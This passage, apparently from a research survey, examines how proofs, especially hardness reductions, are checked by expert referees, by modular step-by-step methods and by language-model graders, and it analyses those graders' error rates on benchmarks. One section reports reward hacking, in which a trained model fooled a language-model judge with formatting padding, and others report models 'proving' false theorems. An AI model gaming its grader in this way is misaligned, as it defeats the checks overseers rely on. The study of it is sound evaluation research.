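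Two isolated readers would probably agree less often than these referees did. The referees worked in the same place and could ask each other mathematical questions, although the organisers told them to reach their own judgments. Many of the solutions were also easy to grade because they were openly incomplete or were attempts to prove a false statement.

*QEDBENCH* is closer to hardness proofs, because its 272 university-level problems include algorithms and graph theory. Its organisers recruited 48 graders with doctoral-level training and matched them to problems in their own areas. Two graders marked each problem independently where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The main results compare model graders with the final scores, so they do not show how much the first two graders disagreed.

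### Expert time and dense prose

Expert grading takes a lot of time. If all 30 First Proof referees worked on both days of the June meeting, they spent about one and a half person-days on each solution. The 48 graders of *QEDBENCH* were much faster, spending more than 1,000 hours on over 1,300 proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof, but their problems came from textbooks and exams rather than research. Generating the proofs costs much less than grading them. GPT-6 Astra's attempts at all ten October problems cost $36, according to First Proof (2026).

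Experts cannot keep up with the largest releases. In October 2026, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems in one day. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 42% came with a complete Lean proof. Reading the other 216 or so at the June referees' pace would take more than 300 working days, and many may exceed First Proof's 12-page limit. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics.

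More money would not solve the problem entirely, because few people can read a proof in a narrow subfield. The First Proof organisers asked the problems' contributors to suggest referees and needed several rounds of invitations to find three for each problem. In one case the pool was so small that a referee's report revealed who wrote it. The referee complained that a solution failed to cite "mine", and the uncited paper was by the mathematician who had contributed the problem.

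Models write in ways that slow the reader down. Referees often found that proofs gave routine steps in detail and glossed over the hardest ones, a pattern *QED* also reports. All three referees of one solution judged it correct, but one found its technical arguments so "interleaved and unmotivated" that checking each line was hard. Another solution, on operator algebras, had the right approach but several gaps, and a referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to rewrite it. Newer models still have this problem. In October, a third of the answers from ProofCouncil, First Proof's top system, received negative average scores for exposition.

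### Readers who fill the gaps

Expert graders can also be too helpful, filling in what a proof leaves out. One solution in the June round used "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees took it to mean a condition from the problem statement, which may well have been the intended meaning, and judged the proof correct on that reading.

Graders at the University of Illinois must interpret anything ambiguous in an answer the wrong way. The university also tells them to look very closely at answers that use words such as "clearly", "trivial" or "just", because these often mark places where the writer trusted intuition instead of working through the details. This approach suits a course that teaches students to write proofs. In a benchmark, it would reduce false acceptances but probably fail some correct proofs for their wording.

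Readers are especially tempted to fill gaps in a proof when they already believe the conclusion. Zeilberger (2026) describes how a Google DeepMind project that translates papers into Lean found a faulty step in his published proof of a lemma, along with an easy fix. The error seemed obvious to him in hindsight, but the journal's referees had missed it. He suspects they read the passage a little too quickly because they believed the lemma, which was true. Someone who grades a model's proof of a known theorem also believes the conclusion before reading the proof.

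The example also shows why a published proof is not a perfect standard. DiCicco and colleagues mention that published NP-completeness proofs sometimes contain inaccuracies and often compress claims that are tedious to prove. A grader who compares a model's answer with such a proof may accept the same gap in both, or mark the model down for a correct step that differs from the reference. To prevent the second mistake, the *QEDBENCH* organisers told graders to give full credit for any valid approach. First Proof had each human solution refereed by an expert before the June round, and the authors revised some of the solutions as a result.

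### A second reader and written reasons

The usual remedy is to have two people grade each proof independently and explain their verdicts. There is some evidence that this helps. Re-examination exposed the five wrong labels in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*. It can also prevent a false rejection. In the June round, one referee flagged an unclear step in a geometry proof, but further analysis showed that the step followed immediately from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks.

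When graders give written reasons, others can check their verdicts. DiCicco and colleagues printed o1's matching proof with the grader's comment, so a reader can work out which part fails. For the 14 o1 answers they did not print, the score tables give only a number, so readers cannot tell from the paper whether a 1 means a broken gadget or a missing sentence. The First Proof reports on the disputed matroid solution also let a reader who disagrees with the rejection see which claim it depended on.

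A second reader helps less if both readers tend to miss the same errors. If each misses a certain kind of error 20% of the time, and their misses are independent, both will miss it 4% of the time. But if both skip the same step because they already believe the theorem, they could both miss the error as much as 20% of the time, and the second reading would then add nothing. Zeilberger's paper had more than one referee, and none of them caught the faulty step.

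## Checking a proof step by step

In step-by-step checking, the checker judges each step of a proof separately, which makes a faulty step harder to miss. A step is correct if its conclusion follows from its stated premises, which may be the theorem's assumptions, definitions, earlier steps or results from the literature.

By this definition, a correct step can have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. A single wrong assertion can therefore make a whole proof unsound even when the rest of the argument is locally valid, as *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* points out. Some datasets use a stricter rule. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier wrong step.

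Even under the stricter rule, a proof can contain only correct steps and still not prove its theorem. *LeanSide* (2026) reports an expert review of 137 proofs that students wrote while trying out a checking tool. Of these, 57 contained a wrong step. Of the other 80, 24 (30%) were incomplete and so did not establish the result. The rate for machine-written reductions could be very different.

### The procedure on a short reduction

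A full check has four stages:

1. Split the proof into claims with one conclusion each.
2. List everything that each claim uses.
3. Check each claim from its list alone, taking the listed premises as true.
4. Check that the claims together cover every proof obligation.

Take RACSO's reduction from Vertex Cover to Dominating Set, and let w be the new vertex that it joins to both ends of an edge uv of the graph G. Suppose both problems ask for at most k vertices. Here is a backward argument:

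> Let D be a dominating set of at most k vertices in the new graph. For each edge uv of G, D dominates the new vertex w, whose only neighbours are u and v. So D contains u or v. The vertices of G in D therefore form a vertex cover of at most k vertices.

| Claim | What it uses | Does it follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. D dominates w | D is a dominating set | Yes |
| 2. The only neighbours of w are u and v | The construction | Yes |
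| 3. D contains u or v | Claims 1 and 2, the definition of "dominates" | No |
| 4. The vertices of G in D form a vertex cover of at most k vertices | Claim 3, the size of D | Yes |

The checker finds the error at claim 3 by writing out the definition. D dominates w if it contains a neighbour of w or w itself, but the proof omits the second case. If G is a single edge and k = 1, D may consist of w alone and contain no vertex of G. Claim 4 is a correct step because it follows from claim 3, though it would count as wrong under Pandit and colleagues' rule. Replacing each new vertex in D with one of its two neighbours repairs the proof, because the resulting set is no larger than D and contains an endpoint of every edge.

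Now suppose the argument opens with "Let D be a dominating set made up of at most k vertices of G". Since w is not a vertex of G, Claim 3 then follows, and all four claims pass. Only the fourth stage can catch the error. The backward direction has to work for every dominating set of the new graph, but no claim covers those that contain new vertices.

### Rewriting a proof into modules

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* describes a way to automate most of this procedure with language models. A model first rewrites the proof as a series of modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof in ordinary mathematical language. A graph records which modules use the conclusions of which others. The graph must not contain a loop, since a loop would make the argument circular. Modules can inherit premises from the lemma or theorem they belong to, so the rewrite doesn't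 have to repeat "let G be connected" in every module.

The model then checks each module in a separate call. Each call includes the module's premises, conclusion and proof, along with the statements of any modules it relies on, which the model assumes are true. In a final call, the "calibrator", the model rereads the original text and decides which of the reported errors are genuine, since some are harmless and others come from the rewriting. The researchers can repeat the process and reject a proof if any run finds an error.

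One olympiad solution first proved that a set S cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly inferred from this that all nonzero members of S have the same sign, but S could contain 1 and −2. The rewrite put the early result next to the proof that misused it, and the checker flagged the invalid inference.

The researchers compared their method with a single call that reads the whole proof and looks for errors. They used three sets of proofs, all from general mathematics and none built around hardness proofs:

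- **Olympiad-level solutions.** In the 200 machine-written solutions from Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs. The module method raised 28% fewer false alarms per proof.
- **Research papers.** The researchers collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected 109 errors. The module method found more of these errors than whole-proof reading, but even after eight runs both missed roughly 40%. Both also reported several other errors per paper, some of which may be real errors that the authors never disclosed.
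- **First Proof solutions.** This set has 16 solutions from the June round on which the referees agreed, with 24 errors. One run of the module method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for whole-proof reading. About three quarters of the errors that each method reported were ones the referees had found.

The First Proof result is the most relevant to research-level proofs, but it is fragile. The methods differ by about three errors out of 24. A language model also judged whether a reported error matched one of the referees', and the researchers disagreed with two of the eight accepted matches they reviewed. Only three of the 16 solutions were correct, so the test gives little information about how often the method rejects correct proofs.

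Much of the benefit seems to come from writing out what each claim assumes, not from splitting the proof into pieces. A single call that read the rewritten proof did better than one that read the original. The researchers also had a model judge each original step in a separate call, with the whole solution as context. This took six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many errors as one call that read the whole proof. Judging each step with only the problem statement as context was worse still. Checking a claim "in isolation" should therefore mean checking it with only its premises as context.

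The method costs about ten times as much as reading the proof as a whole. With the small model used for most of the tests, one run cost about 17 cents instead of 2 per olympiad solution, and 97 cents instead of 9 per research paper.

### Finding the first wrong step

A checker that rejects a wrong proof may have found the error or may have flagged something harmless. Several benchmarks therefore require checkers to locate the first wrong step.

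For Hard2Verify, mathematicians spent over 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps in solutions by three 2025 models to competition problems. The best checker, GPT-5, scored 71% at identifying the first wrong step or recognising that there was none. This score averages its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones. GPT-5 scored 77% when Pandit and colleagues instead asked it to judge every step and took the first one it rejected as its answer. Weak models approved nearly every step.

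*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks each step into smaller inferences and gives each one a specific obligation, such as showing that the cases cover every possibility when a proof splits into cases. It also uses Lean on some of these obligations. It gave exactly the right answer for 81% of 350 olympiad proofs and 84.5% of 200 university-level proofs. GPT-5.4, its underlying model, got 72% and 75% when it judged the proofs directly.

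The first wrong step in a proof may not be the one that invalidates it. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *AdvancedMathBench* that model-written proofs often contain a minor slip, such as a mistake in notation, before the fatal error. They had experts read 888 proofs to the end and mark fatal errors separately from recoverable ones. GPT-5.5 rejected 73% of the invalid proofs, but it both rejected the proof and gave an explanation that agreed with the experts' for only 55% of the invalid proofs, so about a quarter of its correct rejections came with a wrong or incomplete reason.

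The proofs in these benchmarks are quite different from hardness proofs, and no one seems to have published a first-error benchmark for reductions or lower bounds. The problem set that Kong and colleagues use to test proof writing is a little closer, since 17 of its 245 problems are in graph theory. But an olympiad solution is usually about objects that the problem describes, while a reduction builds its own objects and has to account for every solution they allow. A checker could do well on olympiad solutions and still miss the new vertex w in claim 3. The benchmark scores also come from older models, and stronger ones now exist.

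### Checking cited results

A step that cites a theorem needs a separate check against the source, because the model may have misstated or invented the theorem. For the First Proof solutions, the instructions in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* require the checker to find the exact statement online and go through its assumptions one at a time. The checker must also confirm that the proof uses the conclusion as stated, not a stronger one. In a typical mismatch, the theorem holds for almost every x, but the proof needs it for every x. If the checker cannot confirm an assumption, it must report an error.

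Yang and colleagues do something similar for TCSAlgBench. The model writing the proof can consult a fixed library of earlier papers. Before grading, a separate step compares each statement the proof cites from these papers with the original.

In a hardness proof, the most important citation is often the one showing that the source problem is hard. Vertex Cover is correctly cited as NP-hard, but that result does not support a reduction that accepts only bipartite graphs, where Vertex Cover can be solved in polynomial time. Checking that a citation matches its source also does not show that the source is right.

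### Missing cases, shifting definitions and weaker theorems

Checking steps one by one cannot reveal a missing case. Pandit and colleagues describe a solution by Claude Sonnet 4 that writes a number α as a whole number m plus a remainder β. The solution covers odd m and β of at least 2/3, but omits even m with β below 1/3. An open-weight model from ByteDance approved the step. The remedy is to require a proof that the listed cases are the only ones. For a gadget, that means proving that every solution behaves in one of the listed ways.

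A definition can also change between modules. Suppose the backward argument for Dominating Set says that every vertex, including those in D, must have a neighbour in D. This is the definition of a different problem, Total Dominating Set. Claim 3 is correct under this definition, because w's neighbour in D must be u or v. But the forward direction works only with the ordinary definition, since for a single edge uv, the vertex cover {u} contains no neighbour of u. Each direction could pass its own check, yet together they would not prove either problem hard. A checker has to compare definitions across modules as well as within them.

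Finally, the proof may establish a weaker theorem than the one claimed. Suppose the claimed theorem is that a problem is NP-hard on planar graphs, which can be drawn without crossing edges. Every step of the reduction may be correct, but the proof may never show that the constructed graph is planar. The module method, as applied to the First Proof solutions, therefore begins by comparing the theorem each solution proves with the original problem, checking for added assumptions, restrictions to a special case and missing branches.

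### False alarms in long proofs

A checker that rarely makes a mistake on a single step can still reject many correct proofs. Suppose it wrongly flags 1% of correct steps, its errors are independent, and one flag is enough to reject a proof. It then rejects a correct 40-step proof with probability 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. To bring that below 5%, it could wrongly flag only about one correct step in 780.

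False alarms can also make a checker look better than it is. Suppose one of the 40 steps is wrong and the checker misses it 20% of the time. The proof passes only if the checker also raises no false alarm on the other 39 steps, which happens about 68% of the time. The false acceptance rate is therefore about 13.5% instead of 20%, because the checker rejects some wrong proofs only by objecting to correct steps.

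If a second check of each flagged step cleared nine out of ten false alarms, the false rejection rate for the 40-step proof would fall from 33% to about 4%, though the second check might also clear some real errors. In the module method, the calibrator does this second check, and without it the method did worse than whole-proof reading. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a checker that misinterprets a definition may flag every step that uses it. The calculation therefore shows how quickly false rejections increase with proof length, but does not predict the rate for any particular system.

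### How much detail a sketch needs

If a proof sketch includes only the claim that "the clause gadget forces a true literal", the checker has to supply the missing argument. Its verdict then depends on whether the checker can prove the claim, not on whether the author did. Checking the steps is not very informative unless the reduction includes the full construction, a translation of solutions in each direction and a proof of what each gadget forces.

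*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes out the missing details of each step and lists which statements come from the proof, which come from outside, and which are trivial background. The model can call a step flawed only if it can point to a specific error. Steps that it cannot complete stay open, and the system rejects the proof if repeated attempts make no progress.

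On 21 research-level proofs, again from general mathematics, this procedure rejected all ten invalid ones, including two that whole-proof reading had accepted. It also failed to verify three of the eleven valid proofs. In one case, the author had assumed that a group was linear, which is a convention in that field but not part of the general definition. A checker without the field's conventions can therefore find gaps in a sketch that a specialist would consider complete.

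A checker that is allowed to fill gaps may instead accept a flawed proof. The module checker for the First Proof solutions was told to ignore slips that a careful reader could repair immediately. The error in claim 3 arguably qualifies, since the repair takes one sentence. But replacing the new vertices is the only real idea in that backward argument, so a grader who supplies it has done the hard part for the author. A benchmark of reductions should specify whether a proof may omit its treatment of unintended solutions.

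### Silent repairs

A model that rewrites a proof may correct it without marking the change, especially if it can reproduce the standard version. It could turn claim 3 into "we may assume that D contains u or v" and add the replacement argument. Every module would then pass, but the original proof would still be wrong.

The instructions for the module method include "do not repair, optimize, strengthen, or silently fix the proof". In the version for First Proof, if the original asserts a step without proof, the rewrite must do the same or put "None" where the proof would go. Further model calls compare the rewrite with the original and send it back if they find a difference. In the competition and research-paper tests, however, the process continued with the last usable rewrite even if it still had flagged differences after three or five attempts. Removing the comparison from the competition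 test reduced performance only slightly, which suggests that serious silent repairs were uncommon there. But a model has more opportunity to substitute the textbook proof when the reduction is well known.

The calibrator also has to guard against errors that the rewrite introduces. For First Proof, it could dismiss a reported error only by quoting the passage in the original that supplied the missing reasoning.

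Even when a proof has been translated into Lean and checked, the original prose proof may still be wrong. Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, point out that their protocol guarantees the formal proof but not the prose proof it came from. Wang and colleagues describe how this gap can arise even in a short argument. If a prose proof derives b from a and then c from b, a strong prover may derive c from a by a different route, without testing either step.

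## Grading by another language model

Benchmarking produces far more proofs than experts can read. To compare ten model configurations on the 398 theorems of TCSAlgBench, Yang and colleagues generated almost 60,000 attempts. At the pace of the *QEDBENCH* experts, about 45 minutes per proof, grading them would take one person more than 20 years of full-time work. Module-by-module checking by a model is also expensive. Researchers therefore usually have a language model read the whole proof a few times, answering pass or fail each time, and then count the votes.

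### The TCS-Bench and TCSAlgBench graders

TCS-Bench, which Paparas and colleagues released in August 2026, uses Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap Google model, as its grader. The grader receives the theorem, the definitions and lemmas available to the prover, the prover's answer, and the reference proof. Paparas and colleagues prompt it to check whether the steps follow without extra assumptions, whether variables and sets keep their meaning, whether jargon hides missing logic, and whether quantities and boundary cases are exactly right. They call the grader four separate times and accept the proof if it passes at least three.

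The researchers report that the grader was over 90% accurate on 100 proofs labelled by experts, 50 correct and 50 incorrect. In the introduction they call this set "held-out", which normally means that it was not used to develop the system. But in the section on calibration they describe running GEPA, a method that improves prompts automatically, on this same grading task to get a prompt with over 90% accuracy, and they mention no other proofs for testing. They therefore seem to have tuned the grader on the proofs that they used to measure its accuracy, which tends to make the measured accuracy too high. They did not tune it on the benchmark itself, since the labelled proofs come from other tasks.

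Even with fresh proofs, 90 correct verdicts out of 100 would be consistent with a true accuracy between about 82% and 95%. Paparas and colleagues also report only the combined accuracy, not the false acceptance and false rejection rates.

TCSAlgBench, from September 2026, grades each proof with three calls to GPT-5.5, at least two of which must pass it. The grader is given the theorem and the proof but no reference proof. It therefore can't mark a proof down for differing from the published one, but it also has no example of what the crucial step should look like. Before the vote, a citation check reorganises the proof's text, so the three calls grade a rewritten version. If the rewrite fixes an error without flagging it, that could help a wrong proof pass.

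To check the grader, one of the researchers read ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct. If a share e of all accepted proofs were wrong, ten randomly chosen ones would all be correct with probability (1 − e)^10. This probability is 5% when e is about 0.26, so at 95% confidence the audit rules out only error shares above 26%. All ten proofs came from a single model configuration. Because the audit covered only accepted proofs, it can't show how many correct proofs the grader rejected.

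Yang and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.8 grade the same submissions. The table shows how many of the 398 theorems had at least one accepted proof in five runs. GPT-5.5 wrote all these proofs, using four procedures.

| Procedure | GPT-5.5 grader | Opus 4.8 grader |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion between a prover and a critic | 84 | 72 |
| Splitting the theorem into lemmas | 93 | 96 |
| Tree search over ways of splitting it | 96 | 84 |
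| Planning, with revisions to the plan | 101 | 103 |

Planning ranks first and discussion last with either grader, but tree search drops from second to third when Opus grades instead of GPT-5.5. It goes from three theorems ahead of simple splitting to twelve behind, so a difference of a few theorems between procedures means little. The totals also understate how often the graders disagreed. If Opus rejected ten proofs that GPT-5.5 had accepted and accepted ten that GPT-5.5 had rejected, the total might not change.

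### Correcting a score for grader errors

If we know a grader's error rates, we can estimate how many proofs are really correct. Let p be the share of correct proofs, α the false acceptance rate and β the false rejection rate. The grader accepts a share

r = (1 − β)·p + α·(1 − p),

and solving for p gives

p = (r − α) / (1 − α − β).

The table applies this formula to the best single-model score on TCS-Bench (68%) and the best score in the model comparison on TCSAlgBench (23.6%). The error rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones for either benchmark.

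| False acceptance | False rejection | True score if 68% pass | Wrong among accepted | True score if 23.6% pass | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 72.5% | 4% | 17% | 35% |
| 20% | 0% | 60% | 12% | 4.5% | 81% |
| 0% | 20% | 85% | 0% | 29.5% | 0% |
| 2% | 10% | 75% | 1% | 24.5% | 6% |

A grader with the error rates in any of the top three rows would be 90% accurate on a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect proofs. But if such a grader gave a score of 68%, the true score could be anywhere from 60% to 85%, so combined accuracy alone is not enough to correct a score.

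The same grader distorts scores more on a harder benchmark. If it accepts 10% of wrong proofs and rejects 10% of correct ones, a reported score of 68% is too low and a reported score of 23.6% is too high. In the second case, 83% of the proofs are wrong and the grader accepts a tenth of those, so about 33 of the 94 accepted proofs are wrong.

Grader errors shrink the measured differences between models. If the grader accepts 10% of incorrect proofs and rejects 10% of correct ones for every model, a true gap of 20 percentage points appears as 16, but the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change if one model's mistakes are more convincing to the grader than another's.

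For TCSAlgBench, a false acceptance rate of 10% is probably too pessimistic. If 35% of accepted proofs were wrong, an audit of ten random ones would find no errors only about 1% of the time. The low scores are also evidence. When Opus 4.8 at its "high" effort setting answered in a single call, the GPT-5.5 grader accepted one proof out of 398. If most of the rest were wrong, a grader with a 10% false acceptance rate would have accepted nearly 40 of them.

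But weak answers may be easy to reject. In the procedure behind the 23.6%, a critic reads each draft, and the prover revises it for up to ten rounds. A wrong proof that gets past the critic is more likely to get past the final grader too, especially since both prompts draw on the same two earlier projects. We therefore can't infer the false acceptance rate for these revised proofs from the single-call results.

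### Several attempts at one theorem

The score of 23.6% counts a theorem as proved if the grader accepts a proof in any of five runs, so a model has five chances to get a wrong proof accepted. If the grader accepts 5% of wrong proofs and its errors are independent, a model that never wrote a correct proof would still have a 22.6% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of getting credit for each theorem, and would score almost as high as the best model in the comparison.

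According to the published counts, repeated runs did not add many theorems through independent grading errors. After the first run, the grader had accepted proofs of 75 theorems from the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four more runs added 19 of the remaining 323. If the grader had made independent errors at a rate of 5%, those four runs would have added about 60 theorems by mistake alone. Even if all 19 were mistakes, the rate of independent false acceptances would be about 1.5% per run.

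This calculation can't detect errors that repeat. If the model writes the same wrong argument in every run and the grader accepts it every time, the theorem counts as proved from the first run onwards, and later runs give no sign of a problem.

A grader would need a false-acceptance rate of about 1% per attempt to keep the chance of a false acceptance over five independent attempts at 5%. Alternatively, the prover could make five attempts but submit only one for grading.

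Independence also matters for voting. Suppose a single call passes a certain kind of wrong proof 30% of the time. If the calls are independent, at least three of four would pass it 8% of the time, and at least two of three would pass it 22% of the time. TCS-Bench's three-of-four rule is therefore stricter than a two-of-three rule. But if all the calls miss the same unproved step, neither voting rule helps.

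### Models judging their own proofs

Paparas and colleagues found that repeated votes can add little when a model judges its own work. They ran their proof-search system, Colosseum, on two base models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, to get two proofs of each theorem. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its votes were unanimous 93.4% of the time, so they could rarely help separate strong proofs from doubtful ones. They conclude that a model is "a poor judge of its own proof". The percentage does not show that the accepted proofs were wrong, since a correct proof should also be accepted unanimously.

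Critiques by the other model were more useful. The researchers asked it for eight independent critiques of each proof and used the number of passes as the proof's score. The AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct proof scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, was between 0.854 and 0.896. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When Colosseum used these critiques to choose between its two proofs, it submitted an acceptable proof for 213 of the 217 theorems that had one.

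The paper describes no human labels for the 300 benchmark tasks, so "correct" in these figures seems to mean that the TCS-Bench grader accepted the proof. Both models and the grader belong to Google's Gemini family, so they may miss the same errors, and a proof with such an error would count as correct.

Whether the grader belongs to the same model family as the prover may matter less than whether it wrote the proof itself. *QEDBENCH* estimated how much models favour proofs by their own family, after accounting for the proofs' quality and each grader's general strictness. The effects were negligible, ranging from −0.014 to +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the TCSAlgBench model comparison, the Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 graders accepted nearly the same number of Opus proofs. Of about 70 GPT-5.5 proofs, the Opus grader accepted four to six fewer than the GPT-5.5 grader did, which could reflect a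 slight preference by GPT-5.5 for its own proofs or ordinary disagreement. A model that shows no average bias towards its family's proofs can still overlook a gap in a proof it has just written.

### Proofs of false theorems

A false theorem is a simple test of honesty, because any claimed proof of it must be wrong. Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) used false theorems to test models as provers in *BrokenMath*. They took problems from 2025 mathematics competitions, had a model change each into a plausible but false statement, and had a medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad review the results. GPT-5, the best model they tested, produced a "proof" for 28.5% of the 501 false statements.

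GPT-5 "proved" the false version of 38.4% of the problems that originally asked for a proof. The rate also depended on difficulty, at 20.8% when GPT-5 could solve the original problem and 47.2% when it could not. This suggests that a model is most likely to accept a false claim on problems beyond its own knowledge, which are also the problems where a research benchmark most needs a good grader.

The wording of the request made a large difference. Even Qwen3-4B, a small model, correctly disproved most of the false statements when Petrov and colleagues asked it to disprove them. A grader may also find more errors if asked to give a counterexample to each main claim rather than to judge whether the proof is correct, but this experiment did not test that.

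Newer models are much more reliable on this kind of test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, a benchmark in which models try to prove claims that recent research papers have refuted. In the August 2026 edition, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement, but the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, sometimes did. The two benchmarks are not directly comparable, because BrokenArXiv's prompt includes the words "try to prove", which hint that the attempt may fail.

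Both benchmarks test whether a model will write a bad proof, but not whether it will accept someone else's. To test graders of hardness proofs in the same way, one could ask provers for a reduction showing that an easy problem, such as 2-SAT, is NP-hard, and give the results to the grader. Unless P equals NP, every acceptance would be a false acceptance, so one could count these errors without reading the proofs.

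### Leniency compared with experts

The most direct measurements of leniency come from *QEDBENCH*, where seven models graded university-level proofs that experts had also graded. GPT-5.2 Pro, which the researchers call their strongest grader, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. These models are no longer the best available, and the proofs cover general mathematics.

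A grader can pass about as many proofs as the experts and still make many errors, because wrongly passed proofs offset wrongly failed ones in the total. DeepSeek-V3 passed 72.2% of all proofs, close to the experts' 67.7%. But it passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed, which raised its pass rate by about 13 points, and failed 12.3% of those they had passed, which lowered it by about 8.

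Leniency also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's marks averaged 0.36 points above the experts' on the scale from 0 to 1, and Qwen 2.5 Max's averaged 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 were harsher than the experts by about 0.15, perhaps because they objected to steps that specialists customarily leave out. Results for algorithms were mixed, with Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 slightly harsher than the experts. Reductions involve the kind of argument about discrete structures that the models overrated in combinatorics, but there is no separate measurement for grading reductions.

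Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to give higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting (correlations of about 0.17 and 0.16), but typesetting explained only about 3% of the variation in their marks. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency.

We can't use these error rates to correct the scores on TCSAlgBench. If its grader had passed 38% of wrong proofs, every model would have scored at least about 38%, and none came close. TCSAlgBench might have had a stronger grader, a stricter prompt or proofs with more obvious mistakes. Error rates therefore need to be measured on proofs like the ones the grader will judge.

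A model that writes proofs well may still grade them poorly. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, 2026) tested models on 250 pairs of Lean proofs, each with one correct proof and one containing a deliberate error. General-purpose frontier models reached 59.8%, while models that specialise in proving theorems reached 24.4%. In practice Lean itself would check these proofs, and the results may not carry over to proofs written in prose, but they are a reason to test a model's grading directly rather than infer it from how well the model writes proofs.

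### Sensitivity to the prompt

Telling a lenient grader to be strict can go wrong, as *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) shows. Its data come from two university exams, one in computer vision and one in machine learning, in which students wrote code rather than proofs. Two humans had graded each submission independently.

On the computer vision exam, the best model's total differed on average from the average human total by 1.64 points out of 35, while the two human graders differed from each other by 2.61. The researchers then added three sentences to the prompt, telling the model that it was a harsh teaching assistant, that it should award the minimum defensible score, and that it should "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." After this, 14 of 17 open models no longer gave usable marks, and three of those gave almost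 every student zero.

The instructions to withhold credit caused the effect, not the harsh tone. In tests on three models, the sentence about partial credit by itself made two of them stop grading. That sentence contradicts the prompt's rubric, which awards partial credit, but Habibullah and colleagues found that this conflict explains only some of the failures.

On the machine learning exam, the same three sentences made ten of the 17 models grade less accurately and seven more accurately. Those seven had been marking too generously, and the harsh instructions happened to offset this. The leading commercial models changed less. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points on the computer vision exam and from 3.54 to 3.70 on the machine learning exam, which has a longer scale.

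A pass-or-fail proof grader gives no partial credit, so this conflict does not arise. But a stricter prompt may still reduce false acceptances, increase false rejections, or do both, and the effect can differ between models and sets of problems. Anyone who changes a grader's prompt or model therefore has to measure both error rates again.

Stricter grading instructions may also have little or no effect. In *QEDBENCH*, GPT-5.2 Pro graded the same proofs under a general rubric and under one that penalised using advanced theorems without deriving them. Its marks correlated with the experts' at 0.69 under one rubric and 0.67 under the other. The model graders were still lenient when asked for a strict pass or fail instead of a mark.

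### Training a prover against a grader

A grader's weaknesses matter more if developers use its verdicts to train the prover. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. If the grader reliably accepts some kind of bad answer, the model will tend to produce more of it.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows, on school arithmetic, that a model can learn to fool a language-model judge. The researchers replaced an exact check of the answers with a small language model as the judge. The judge's scores rose sharply during training, but true accuracy on test problems peaked early. The model had learned to fool the judge by filling its answers with extra brackets and web formatting tags. Limiting how training could change the model prevented the worst of this.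 With these limits, a weaker judge also did as well as a stronger judge without them.

Proof training has gone better with a better grader. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write olympiad proofs, using GPT-OSS-20B to grade them against a detailed marking scheme for each problem. An experienced evaluator read a sample of the finished model's proofs and found no clear sign that it had learned to trick graders. The evaluator agreed with the automatic marks on most problems, although the automatic marks were sometimes slightly too high. On one problem the two differed widely because the evaluator found an algebraic error and too many gaps in a long calculation.

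This evidence is encouraging but limited. One person read a sample, and the automatic marks in the comparison came from Gemini 3 Pro, not from the grader used in training. Reinforcement learning also raised the model's scores unevenly, from 33.3% to 44.9% on ProofBench but only from 39.5% to 40.0% on IMO-ProofBench, another set of olympiad problems. The marking schemes used in training follow ProofBench's method, so the model may have learned partly to satisfy that style of marking, though differences between the two sets of problems could also explain the gap.

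A prover may learn to write hardness proofs that only look like valid reductions. A grader that rewards a section labelled as the backward direction, without checking that the argument covers every solution, would encourage more proofs like o1's biclique answer. Researchers could check for this by regularly comparing the grader's verdicts with the results of testing the constructions on specific instances. If the grader's pass rate rises while the constructions fail as often as before, the prover is learning to get incorrect proofs past the grader.

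### Rubrics and reference solutions

Model graders improve when they are told what to look for. Yang and colleagues describe ProofGrader, a 2026 grading system that gets better scores by giving the model a reference solution and a rubric and by combining several verdicts. *QEDBENCH* reports that marks from this line of work correlate closely with those of human judges on olympiad problems.

Qu and colleagues used the same approach to write their marking schemes. For each problem, Gemini 3 Pro wrote a seven-point rubric that lists intermediate results that earn credit, common mistakes that earn none, and point deductions. In their example, a solution gets one point for an inequality, four for showing that a sequence is bounded, and two for showing that it repeats. The grader then has to look for particular results instead of forming a general impression.

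This is consistent with the small effect of changing rubrics in *QEDBENCH*, because that paper compared two detailed rubrics rather than grading with and without one.

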